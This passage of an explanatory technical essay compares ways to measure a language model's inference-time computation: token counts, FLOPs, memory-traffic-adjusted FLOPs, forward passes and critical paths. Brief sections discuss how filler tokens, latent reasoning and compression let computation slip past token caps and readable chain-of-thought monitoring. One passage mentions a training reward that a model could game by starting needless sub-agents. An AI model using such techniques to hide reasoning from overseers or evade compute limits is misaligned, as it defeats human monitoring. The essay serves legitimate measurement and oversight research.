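# Alternatives to token counts as measures of inference-time computation

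## What a token count leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and current models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Inference-time computation is the computation a trained model performs while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Most people who measure it count tokens. More tokens usually mean more computation, so the count shows roughly how much computation the model used on a question, and limiting tokens is a simple way to limit that computation.

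Token counts don't always reliably measure inference-time computation. A model can compute over meaningless tokens, compute in internal states that never become text, or pack more reasoning into each token than before. Engineers and safety researchers could instead measure other things: the total arithmetic, the number of times the network runs, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, the number of attempts and checks on them, or the difficulty of what the model can do without written reasoning. Following one question through one model is the easiest way to see how these quantities differ.

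### One question, a thousand tokens

The reference model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. It has 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights), 40 layers and a width of 4,096. It is dense, meaning it uses every weight to process every token. These dimensions are ordinary; IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* lists a dense model with 8 billion parameters and the same number of layers and width.

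Suppose someone asks a model with 40 layers how many ways eight people can sit round a table if two of them refuse to sit side by side, and that the question is 20 tokens long. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the 20 lists pass through the layers together. Each layer first mixes in information from the lists at earlier positions, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. The lists that the layers produce are called hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token. This whole process is called a forward pass.

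The model reads the question in a single pass, called prefill, because it can process all the question's tokens in parallel. Decoding comes next and is slower because each pass produces only one token, which then becomes input to the next pass. To avoid recomputing earlier positions at every pass, the system stores the results that later positions need in the KV cache (K and V stand for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of list that attention uses). Prefill fills the cache, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, and decoding adds to it with every token.

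Very little of what a model computes at a position ends up in the text. With its chosen layout, IBM's model stores 81,920 numbers in the cache for each position, but the token at that position carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries.

Suppose a model is asked how many ways eight people can sit in a circle if two enemies must not be neighbours. If it had to answer immediately, it would have one forward pass to find the number. Usually it writes a chain of thought first, in which it calculates that there are 5,040 arrangements, subtracts the 1,440 that put the enemies together, and gets 3,600. It may then check the result another way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes such text as working memory because of how a transformer passes information along. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier positions,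 but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. An intermediate result such as 5,040 therefore becomes available to the first layer only when the model writes it out and reads it back in.

In the baseline case, the reasoning runs to 1,000 tokens. The model makes 1,000 forward passes, one per token (the prefill pass produces the first). Each pass needs the token from the previous pass, so the passes form a sequential chain of up to 40,000 layers. The computation takes about 16 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting one multiplication and one addition per weight per token.

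The token count is a very good measure in this case. If the reasoning grows to 2,000 tokens, the number of passes and the length of the longest possible chain both double, and the amount of arithmetic approximately doubles.

### Why people count tokens

The count is also convenient because customers can use it to measure and limit reasoning they cannot read. OpenAI does not show customers its models' raw reasoning, but it reports how many tokens the reasoning used. In an example record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and the customer can set a limit on total output tokens. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays and may get no visible answer, so OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.

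Anthropic offers a hard limit on the tokens in each request and an advisory budget for longer jobs, which covers everything the model does in response to one instruction, including tool use. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. Over three requests, the model uses 19,000 tokens: 15,000 that it writes and 4,000 that it reads in tool results. Both kinds count equally toward the budget, although the model reads tokens in parallel and writes them one at a time.

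Anthropic describes a task budget as a cap on the total work. A separate setting, effort, governs how thoroughly the model reasons about each step, and in the company's summary "effort tunes depth, and task budgets tune breadth". Effort is only soft guidance, since the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much (Anthropic, *Steering thinking*). A single token count therefore combines the amount of work, the number of steps taken in sequence and the breadth of the search, and a total of 19,000 tokens does not show how much of each there was.

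Token counts are an even cruder measure across the whole industry. Epoch AI cites 1.2 billion tokens a second for Google and 60 trillion in one month for Meta's staff, but warns that outsiders don't know the average size of the models involved. A token from a model with ten times the weights takes roughly ten times the arithmetic. Prompt length also matters a great deal, even when the model and chips are the same. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second from one large open model with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. With longer prompts, the chips must process far more input for every token they generate, and each new token requires reading a longer cache.

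### Work and depth

Model size and prompt length affect how much computation each token takes, and a careful count could correct for them. It is harder to correct for the difference between the total amount of computation and the number of sequential steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference with Sudoku. Many of the blanks in an easy puzzle are independent, so a solver can fill them in any order, whereas each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others.

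Twenty easy puzzles, at three minutes each, take one person an hour, and a single hard puzzle might take just as long. Twenty people could finish the easy puzzles in three minutes, but they would still need about an hour for the hard one, because most of them would be waiting for someone else to fill in a blank. Computer scientists call the total number of operations the work. The depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it. Extra processors can reduce the running time towards the depth, but not below it.

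Liu and colleagues complain that papers on scaling usually report computation as a single number of FLOPs, as if width and depth were interchangeable. A token count has the same fault. Here are three ways in which the reference model can get through 1,000 tokens:

| What happens to the 1,000 tokens | Arithmetic | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads them in a prompt | about 16 trillion FLOPs | 40 layers |
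| The model writes them as ten separate attempts of 100 tokens | about 16 trillion FLOPs | 4,000 layers |
| The model writes them as one chain of thought | about 16 trillion FLOPs | 40,000 layers |

Every row has the same token count and the same work, but the depth varies a thousandfold. Whether the extra depth helps depends on the question. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem that is serial in general can have easy instances, and that a parallel method may get close enough to the right answer for practical use.

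Safety researchers also care about depth because it affects how much of a model's reasoning can be monitored. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) write in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer does a vast amount of computation in parallel but only a little in sequence, unless it writes a chain of thought. Any long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through text, which a person or a monitoring program may be able to read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of computation with no readable step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this length is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer, if its written tokens count as readable.

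### Three loopholes

Using token counts to measure reasoning assumes that the tokens have meaningful content, that every reasoning step produces a token, and that a token represents about as much reasoning as it did last year. For each assumption, there is a technique that makes it false. We call these techniques "loopholes" for convenience, but people who use them may not be trying to evade anything, and some of the techniques simply save money.

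Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, have no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) put dots where a chain of thought would go and found that the hidden states at those positions can still perform computation that later tokens use. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports the same ability in much larger models that had no special training for it. The extra positions let the model do more computation in parallel, but they do not provide the serial computation that written steps do.

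Latent reasoning takes place in hidden states instead of text. In the design that *Ulterior Motives* (2026) examines, the system skips choosing a token and feeds the hidden state directly back in as the next input. For the reference model, that means passing on 4,096 numbers instead of one token. Ordinary decoding "tightly couples intermediate computation with discrete token generation" (*Tyler*, 2026). Latent reasoning removes that coupling, and so does a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it emits a token.

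Compression means training or prompting a model to reach the same answers with fewer reasoning tokens. The model may write terse notes instead of sentences, or it may stop using human language altogether, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), where it reasons in a small number of specially trained abstract tokens. If 200 tokens now do what 1,000 did, the forward passes and the arithmetic also fall to a fifth. The token count still tracks the computation, but a 1,000-token cap chosen for the longer style now allows five times as much reasoning.

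### Two tests for a better measure

A replacement for the token count must resist loopholes and be monitorable, and a measure can be good at one and useless for the other. A measure resists a loophole if it still tracks the computation when the loophole is being used. It is monitorable if someone other than the model can read it on a running system.

The phrase "someone other than the model" excludes self-reports, because a model's statement about how hard it thought is more text from the system being measured. The phrase doesn't specify who that someone is. The company that runs a model can log things on its servers that a paying customer never sees, and an outside auditor may have more or less access than the customer. "On a running system" excludes figures that come only from laboratory experiments. Such figures may be informative, but nobody can use them to stop a particular request that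 has gone on too long.

The token count is hard to beat on the second test. The server records it, the customer receives it with every response, and either can act on it. It does much worse on the first test. If the reference model took the thousand steps of the baseline case in hidden states and then wrote "3,600", the usage record would show only a handful of output tokens, even though the chips would have done the same 16 trillion FLOPs.

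## Counting all the arithmetic: total inference FLOPs

The most direct alternative to counting tokens is to count total inference FLOPs, meaning all the floating-point operations a system performs between receiving a question and returning its answer. This total includes all the computation in hidden steps as well as written ones.

Unlike tokens, FLOPs can also be meaningfully added across models of different sizes. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model help a 4-billion-parameter model answer test questions. In one arrangement, the larger model wrote a message of roughly a thousand tokens, which the smaller one read before answering. In the other, the larger model read the question without writing anything, and a trained adapter converted its KV cache into a form the smaller model could use directly. A count of message tokens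 would put the second arrangement at zero, but it used 7.95 trillion FLOPs per question, compared with 33.91 trillion for the first. These estimates multiply each model's tokens by twice its parameters and add the results, leaving out attention and the adapter's computation.

Repeated attempts also add to the total. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) budgets 2Nk FLOPs per token for k attempts by a model with N parameters, so one attempt by an 8-billion-parameter model uses as many FLOPs per token as eight attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studies models that solve Sudoku and other puzzles. It counts their FLOPs with a profiler, software that works out the FLOPs of each call the system made, and includes the candidates that the system rejected.

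### The formula, term by term

Almost all of a transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply a token's list of numbers. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so N weights require about 2N FLOPs per token, or about 16 billion for the reference model.

Attention adds a second term, because each layer also computes with numbers from the cache. For every earlier position, the layer compares the current token with the stored key, which takes 2 FLOPs per unit of width, and then adds a share of the stored value, which takes 2 more. With L layers, width d and a context of S tokens:

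FLOPs per token ≈ 2N + 4 × L × d × S

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same two terms. In the reference model, each earlier position adds 4 × 40 × 4,096, or 655,360 FLOPs. That is tiny next to the 16 billion FLOPs for the weights, but the attention term grows with the context. A standard transformer with L layers of width d has about 12 × L × d² weights: 4d² per layer in the matrices that prepare and finish attention, and 8d² in the rest of the layer. At two FLOPs per weight, they take 24 × L × d² FLOPs per token. Attention takes 4 × L × d for each earlier position, so the two terms are equal at a context of 6d tokens, or about 24,600 for a width of 4,096.

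The same ratios hold for a real model. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) lists the dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Adding up the FLOPs for its matrices gives 3.44 billion per token, almost exactly twice its 1.7 billion parameters. Attention uses as many FLOPs as the matrices inside the layers when the context reaches 12,288 tokens, again six times the model's width.

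For the reference model answering the 20-token seating question, the totals in trillions of FLOPs are:

| Tokens written | Weights | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 33 | 193 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 3,280 | 4,880 |

In the baseline case, the 2N term alone gives 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Reading the question and computing attention each add about 2 percent, so the short formula is good enough. It is inadequate for long reasoning, where a hundred times as many tokens takes nearly three hundred times the arithmetic. Attention makes up half of the running total only at about 49,000 tokens. This is later than the point where it makes up half of the arithmetic for a single token, because the total includes early tokens, which had few previous tokens to attend to.

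In practice, FLOP totals include not quite every operation. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* counts matrix multiplications but omits the smaller steps between them, such as normalization and sampling. The profiler in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* also covers mainly matrix multiplications. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) includes one of the smaller steps. For a prompt, it also counts attention between every pair of positions, including later positions that a token cannot attend to, which doubles the prompt's attention term. Totals from different papers are comparable only if the papers follow the same counting conventions.

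### Adjustments for real systems

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few, so N has to be the number of active parameters. Erdil counts all the attention and vocabulary weights, plus the fraction of the expert weights that a token uses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It uses 98 billion FLOPs per token before attention is counted, whereas a dense model of the same size would use 3.2 trillion. The smaller Flash model has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so it does only 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the 8-billion-parameter reference model.

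Reading a token takes about the same arithmetic as writing one at the same position, so prefill needs no separate formula. *AVIS* (2026), which covers models that also take images, therefore multiplies the average FLOPs per token by the total number of tokens read and written, then adds the image encoder's FLOPs.

The total does depend on whether the system has to process the prompt. If the results for a prefix are already cached, the 2N term applies only to new tokens, and *Share More, Search Less* (2026) counts cached requests this way. The attention term remains because the new tokens still attend to the whole prefix. Suppose the reference model makes ten attempts of 100 tokens each at a question with a 10,000-token prompt. Processing the prompt once and sharing the cache takes about 215 trillion FLOPs in total, compared with about 1,950 trillion for the same output if the model processes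 the prompt separately for each attempt.

Sparse attention limits how many earlier positions a token attends to. With a limit of 512, the reference model's attention term would stay at 0.3 billion FLOPs per token however long the context grew, whereas full attention over 100,000 tokens takes 66 billion. Choosing the 512 positions also takes arithmetic, which a total FLOP count should include. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which 21 layers use an indexer to scan candidate positions before attention reads at most 512 of them. In one variant of the experiment, the indexer scanned 3.30 times as many positions as in the unmodified model, while the limit on reading stayed the same.

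Numerical precision is harder to handle, because an operation on 4-bit numbers takes a chip less work than one on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek converts its figures into "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", meaning 8-bit operations. By that measure, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor V3.2 at a context of a million tokens, even though it has more active parameters. But the conversion depends on hardware. V4 stores most of its expert weights in 4 bits. Current chips have the same peak speed when multiplying these weights by 8-bit numbers as when multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek calculates that future chips could be a third more efficient. It seems safer to report the raw number of operations with their precision.

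### When tokens are good enough

Even after all these corrections, token counts and FLOPs often give similar results. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) measured both in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*. Their method tries to stop a model's reasoning once its answer has settled. At each paragraph break, the system adds a short phrase that forces the model to give an answer, lets it write at most 24 tokens, and checks whether the answer agrees with the previous ones. Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, these probes added between 45% and 85% to the original reasoning's token count, and between 43% and 83% to its FLOPs.

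Lee and colleagues point out that token counts can overstate the computation a probe uses, since the probe reuses the cached prefix. Here the overstatement was small, and switching to FLOPs changed accuracy at a given budget by only 0.01 to 0.02. The formula predicts a small change because each ratio compares tokens from a single model, written at broadly similar context lengths, and neither count includes the prefix again.

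Token counts and FLOPs would no longer agree if the system discarded its cache. Suppose the reference model, in its 1,000-token chain, answers a 30-token probe after every 100 tokens. The ten probes add 300 tokens. Without a cache, the model would also have to reread the reasoning before each probe, which would add 5,500 more. Token counts and FLOPs also diverge when a system mixes models of different sizes, when one answer is far longer than another, or when the model runs its layers without emitting anything.

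If none of this applies, an even simpler count is enough. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) uses one fixed model and calls of similar size, and shows that FLOPs are then proportional to the number of calls. It leaves out the computation used to check answers, which it treats as negligible or equal for every method.

### Memory traffic

Engineers who serve models rightly complain that FLOP counts leave out the time chips spend waiting for data, which is often most of their time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second but reads only about 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To write one token for one user, the chip must read all the reference model's weights, which take up 16 billion bytes at 16-bit precision. Reading them takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds.

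One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, which reduces the reading time per user. By Erdil's formula, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time on this chip at about 300 simultaneous requests. Each user's conversation has its own KV cache, so users can't share those reads.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, propose a corrected unit, "eFLOPs", or equivalent FLOPs:

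eFLOPs = arithmetic + memory traffic × I

Here I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte, about 300 for an H100. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume that the operator serves many users together, so they count the memory traffic from reading the cache but not the weights. With the cache layout of IBM's 8-billion-parameter model, each earlier position takes up 163,840 bytes. Looking back at one position takes 0.66 million FLOPs of arithmetic, plus memory traffic equivalent to 49 million. Including memory traffic raises the baseline case from 17 trillion FLOPs to about 42 trillion eFLOPs, and a 10,000-token answer from 193 trillion to about 2,700 trillion.

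This correction changes which model looks economical. Counting parameter arithmetic alone, 8,000 tokens from a model with 14 billion parameters cost about as much as 24,000 from one with 4 billion. With the attention and memory costs, Sadhukhan and colleagues find, they buy only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model. Small models have large caches for their size: Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 gigabytes of weights but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family needs only 8. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the 14-billion-parameter model was usually a better use of the budget than smaller ones. Earlier studies based on FLOPs had made the small models look too good. (Sadhukhan and colleagues note that this may not hold on a personal computer, where the weights can dominate the traffic.)

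This argument is convincing about cost but much weaker about how much a model computed, because moving a number from memory to a processor involves no reasoning. The eFLOP total also changes when the same model gives the same answer on a different chip. FLOP and eFLOP totals sometimes move in opposite directions. Erdil describes multi-head latent attention, a way of compressing the cache that is unrelated to latent reasoning. In DeepSeek-V3, it quadruples the arithmetic of attention but greatly reduces memory traffic.

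eFLOPs also don't fully explain speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain-language companion to Erdil's paper, divides the time for a forward pass into arithmetic, memory access, network transfer and fixed delays, and identifies network delay as a critical bottleneck when models have to run fast. An operator planning a data centre needs to account for all four, and may do better to measure time, energy or price directly. Plain FLOPs are the better unit for comparing how much two models computed.

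### Work outside the model

A model that can run programs can use them to do part of the work. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five AI agents on two machines and separated the time spent running the model from the time spent running its tools, which mostly use ordinary processors (CPUs). In an agent that answers questions from a 115-gigabyte collection of documents, searching the collection took 81 to 83 percent of the time on the first machine and up to 89 percent on the second. In a coding agent, running commands and Python programs took 25 to 38 percent on the first machine and up to 65 percent on the second.

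These shares measure time and can't be converted into operations. The second machine had a faster graphics chip, so the model finished sooner and the tools' share could rise without the tools doing any more work. Other agents spent some of their time waiting for web pages. Still, a FLOP count for the model alone leaves out a large part of what such systems do.

Adding the tools' operations to the total would not help much. Suppose the reference model answers the seating question by writing a 60-token program that lists all 5,040 arrangements and checks each one. The model uses about a trillion FLOPs to write the program. The program makes some 40,000 comparisons and executes perhaps a few million machine instructions in all. Those instructions would be a negligible part of the total even though they did the counting, and most of them are not floating-point operations.

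A separate log of tool use, perhaps in processor cycles, would be more informative. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) gives some support for that unit. It finds that core speed affects how long agents' tasks take more than any other factor tested, while memory latency matters little, which suggests that the processors spend most of this time executing instructions. But such a log would not fix the problem with a FLOP cap, because a model that may call programs can solve problems far beyond what its own arithmetic would allow.

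### One total for unlike computations

Total FLOPs include useless computation. A token that repeats the question, or a filler dot, takes as many FLOPs as a token that helps solve the problem. Lee and colleagues designed their stopping rule partly because models often continue reasoning after the answer has settled. A rising total is therefore poor evidence that a model is thinking harder, but the total is still adequate for setting a limit, because it is an upper bound on the useful computation inside the model.

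The remaining, more serious weakness, which Liu and colleagues complain about, is that FLOPs measure the amount of computation but almost nothing about its depth. Even with attention included, ten attempts of 100 tokens take only slightly fewer FLOPs (under 2 percent) than one chain of 1,000, and only because each token attends to fewer earlier tokens on average. The gap widens with length, and one chain of 100,000 tokens takes about three times as many FLOPs as a hundred chains of 1,000.

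That comes only from the longer context, so it is not a reliable signal of depth. With sparse attention most of it disappears, even though the single chain is still a hundred times as long as each of the others. Any FLOP limit on the part of a system that people cannot read has the same problem, because the limit alone does not show whether the system uses its FLOPs on a few wide steps or on many narrow sequential ones.

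## Counting forward passes and the longest chain of steps

Counting forward passes captures some of the information about sequence that a FLOP total loses. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about the same arithmetic as writing them, but reading takes one pass and writing takes 1,000. The serving software (the program that schedules requests and runs the model on the chips) starts each pass and can log it. The definition of a pass also doesn't depend on the tokenizer, the method of cutting text into tokens. If another tokenizer cut the same prompt into 1,300 tokens, the model would still read it in one pass. Finer cutting does increase the number of passes needed to write an answer, but the higher count reflects additional runs of the network.

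A countable pass is one run of a model's layers, from input to output, that processes at least one token of a given request. Servers usually handle many users' requests in the same run, which then counts once for each request. Some servers also split long prompts, so with a limit of 2,048 tokens per run, a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes four runs. These four runs are best logged as one pass, because splitting the prompt doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent layers. To process a piece of the prompt, each layer needs only the output of the layer below it for that piece and the earlier ones.

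For ordinary decoding, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, give the depth of an answer with T tokens to a prompt with S tokens as:

depth of the answer = D(S) + D(S + 1) + … + D(S + T − 1)

Here D(n) is the depth of one pass with n tokens of context. The first term covers prefill, which also produces the first token, and each later term covers a pass that produces one more. D(n) grows only logarithmically with n, so the total depth is roughly proportional to the number of passes, T.

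### Several tokens from one pass

Sequential passes are slow, so engineers have looked for ways to get more than one token from each. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a method that pairs a large model with a small, fast one. The small model predicts the next few tokens, one at a time. The large model then processes all the predicted tokens in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at each position.

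The software goes through the guesses in order. It accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. If it accepts every guess, the large model's pass that checked them also supplies one extra token. The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a sentence of 38 tokens took nine passes of the large model.

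If the small model makes g guesses at a time, and each has the same independent chance *a* of acceptance, the average is:

tokens per large-model pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, this comes to 3.69. The table applies it to the reference model's 1,000-token answer, assuming the small model has 80 million parameters and 4 layers.

| | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
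|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large-model passes | 1,000 | about 271 |
| Small-model passes | 0 | about 1,355 |
| Arithmetic | 16 trillion FLOPs | 26 trillion FLOPs |
| Longest chain | 40,000 layers | about 16,000 layers |

The amount of arithmetic rises because each large-model pass processes six positions and the software discards some of the results. The total number of passes also rises, to about 1,626, so a pass count means little unless the reader knows which model made the passes.

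The text is statistically the same, so it would be odd to conclude that the large model reasoned only a quarter as much. Its own chain is shorter because the small model supplied the tokens in between. But a cap of 1,000 large-model passes would now allow about 3,700 tokens of reasoning, and the number of tokens per pass varies. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the prompt and the pair. With five guesses, that range gives 2.9 to 4.7 tokens per pass.

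Multi-token prediction uses a component trained for a particular model to guess several tokens ahead. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, tested it on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, with two guesses per pass. Each pass of the main model produced a median of 2.37 tokens for plain text, 2.58 for reasoning problems and 2.60 for tool calls. On the reasoning problems, a cycle of guessing and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.4 for an ordinary pass, and output rose from 97 to 205 tokens a second.

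vLLM, the open-source serving software in Sah's experiment, logged the acceptance figures about every ten seconds, as averages that could cover several requests. An exact count for one request would need a finer log. Traces of chip activity are a poor substitute. In Sah's traces of ordinary decoding, the main repeating block of work appeared only 0.65 to 0.78 times per token, and Sah warns against inferring accepted tokens from such counts.

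### Denoising steps

Text diffusion models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill them in over a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026). Each step is one forward pass that predicts every remaining blank, and the software keeps some of the predictions. The operator can choose how many tokens to fill in per step, and filling in more trades quality for speed. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, the number of denoising steps also measures the length of the chain of sequential steps.

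A count of forward passes has to include the passes that don't denoise. *One Block Ahead* (2026) studies DiffusionGemma, which writes an answer in blocks and can stop refining a block early. For an answer with K blocks and F denoising passes in total, the paper counts 1 + (K − 1) + F forward passes: one to read the prompt, K − 1 to add each finished block except the last to the cache, and F to denoise. A 1,000-token answer in four blocks, with 20 denoising passes per block, would take 84 forward passes, which is about 12 tokens per pass.

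*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes Diffuplex, a diffusion model that finalizes 13 tokens per pass. Each pass processes 256 positions, or about 20 for each finished token. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, Diffuplex would need a thirteenth of the passes but, leaving attention aside, about 20 times the arithmetic. Its top speed of 1,872 tokens a second is less than five times the 394 of Nemotron-3 Omni, which writes one token per pass. Diffusion models don't always save passes. DIFFA-2, an older one in the same comparison, needs nearly three per token.

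### What a pass count hides

Even in ordinary decoding, the amount of arithmetic in a pass varies greatly with the model, the context length and the number of tokens processed. One pass of the reference model takes about 16 billion FLOPs to generate a token in a short context, but about 193 trillion to process a 10,000-token prompt.

A log may also record too few passes. Serving software could easily log all the loops of a looped transformer as one pass. *dLoop* (2026) corrects for this in a looped diffusion model by counting every layer run, including repeats. The model has 32 layers and each extra loop reruns six of them, so a step with k extra loops counts as (32 + 6k)/32 passes, or about 1.56 with three loops. Counting each step as one pass would have overstated the model's speed.

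A useful log would therefore record the model, the number of positions processed, the context length and the number of layers run for each pass. Readers could calculate FLOPs from this log, but they could not recover the number of passes from a FLOP total.

### Total work and critical path

When a system runs several models in parallel, the total number of forward passes, like total FLOPs, doesn't distinguish many short attempts from one long chain. Engineers therefore report the whole system's work and depth separately. Here, work is the total number of passes, and depth is the number of passes in the longest chain of dependent passes, called the critical path.

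Suppose a coordinator assigns research to ten sub-agents, all copies of the reference model. The coordinator writes instructions in 100 passes. Each sub-agent then works independently for 2,000 passes, and the coordinator reads their reports and writes an answer in another 100 passes.

Total work = 100 + 10 × 2,000 + 100 = 20,200 passes

Critical path = 100 + 2,000 + 100 = 2,200 passes

The total is about nine times the critical path. If one sub-agent ran for 5,000 passes, the total would rise only 15 percent, to 23,200, but the critical path would more than double, to 5,200. The same calculation applies when a system samples many answers and keeps the best.

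The length of the longest chain is the sum of the depths of stages that follow one another, counting only the deepest of any parts that run at the same time. Besta and colleagues apply this rule to training systems in which several models assess the same answer. This stage is as deep as the deepest model if the models run on separate devices, but the depths add up if the models share devices and take turns. Similarly, if the ten sub-agents took turns on one chip, the chip would make 20,200 passes in a row, although no sub-agent needed another's results. Anyone reporting a critical path should therefore say whether it reflects the dependencies between steps or the operator's scheduling.

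### Critical steps at Moonshot

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has used a critical path to train a model. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "agent swarm", in which a main agent can either use a tool itself or start a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The report divides a task into stages and defines:

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

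A step here is an action such as a tool call, so it may take many forward passes. The main agent typically takes one step per stage. Moonshot limited critical steps instead of total steps in training and evaluation, so starting more sub-agents helped only if it shortened the longest branch.

That limit alone didn't teach the model to delegate well. The main agent tended to go back to doing everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for starting sub-agents. A model could earn that reward by starting many unnecessary sub-agents, so Moonshot added a second reward for completed subtasks. It phased out both rewards during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that Moonshot has published too little detail about the method for outsiders to reproduce it.

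Moonshot measured the time savings on WideSearch, which tests whether an agent can gather information from many sources. The swarm reached the same score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup grew as the target score rose from 30 to 70 percent. The announcement on Kimi's website gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps. Either critical steps predicted execution time very well here, or Moonshot used one figure for both.

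The swarm's final scores were also higher, at 79.0 percent versus 72.7 on WideSearch and 78.4 versus 60.6 on BrowseComp, which tests finding facts that are hard to locate online. But the swarm didn't necessarily use less computation. On BrowseComp, Moonshot allowed the main agent 15 steps and each sub-agent 100. If every main-agent step started a group of sub-agents, the critical path could reach 15 × 101, or 1,515 steps. With ten sub-agents in each group, the total across all agents could reach 15,015. A cap on critical steps limits how many steps a system takes in sequence, but not the total number of steps.

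The gap in these examples is tenfold because the work is divided perfectly. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured much smaller gaps on BrowseComp, again counting tool calls. Across five models with sub-agents available, total steps were only 1.39 to 1.71 times the critical path. These figures aren't directly comparable with Moonshot's, because Wu and colleagues compare a run's total with its own critical path, whereas Moonshot compares a swarm with a separate run by a single agent. The tasks probably matter too, since finding one obscure fact often means following one clue to the next, while a broad search is easy to split up.

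The ratio is also a poor measure of whether the parallel work was useful. Before Wu and colleagues' training, the model Ling-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.69, and sub-agents lowered its accuracy from 59.0 to 58.0 percent. After training, the ratio was almost unchanged at 1.71, but sub-agents raised accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate the ratio, and they report it together with accuracy, critical path and total tokens.

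### Turns and tool calls

Tool calls and turns are coarser units than passes. A turn is everything a model writes between one outside input, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and the next. One turn can include several tool calls. Counting tool calls and turns shows how often a system acts on the outside world or receives new information from it, which a pass count does not.

Step counts can also track tokens fairly well within one setup. For the five models that Wu and colleagues compared, multiplying each model's critical path by its ratio gives a rough total of steps. Dividing each model's token use by its total gives between about 780 and 1,040 tokens per step, a narrow range for models of very different sizes. But all five were doing the same kind of task with the same tools, and a model need not stay in that range. An agent limited to 100 tool calls may still write 50 tokens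 or 50,000 before each call.

Step counts also don't include the work a tool does after the model calls it. A program that checks all 5,040 seating arrangements counts as one tool call, the same as a command that prints the date. Wu and colleagues leave out differences in how long tools take, communication overhead and competition for hardware, so their ratio doesn't measure real time saved.

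## Measuring serial depth between readable steps

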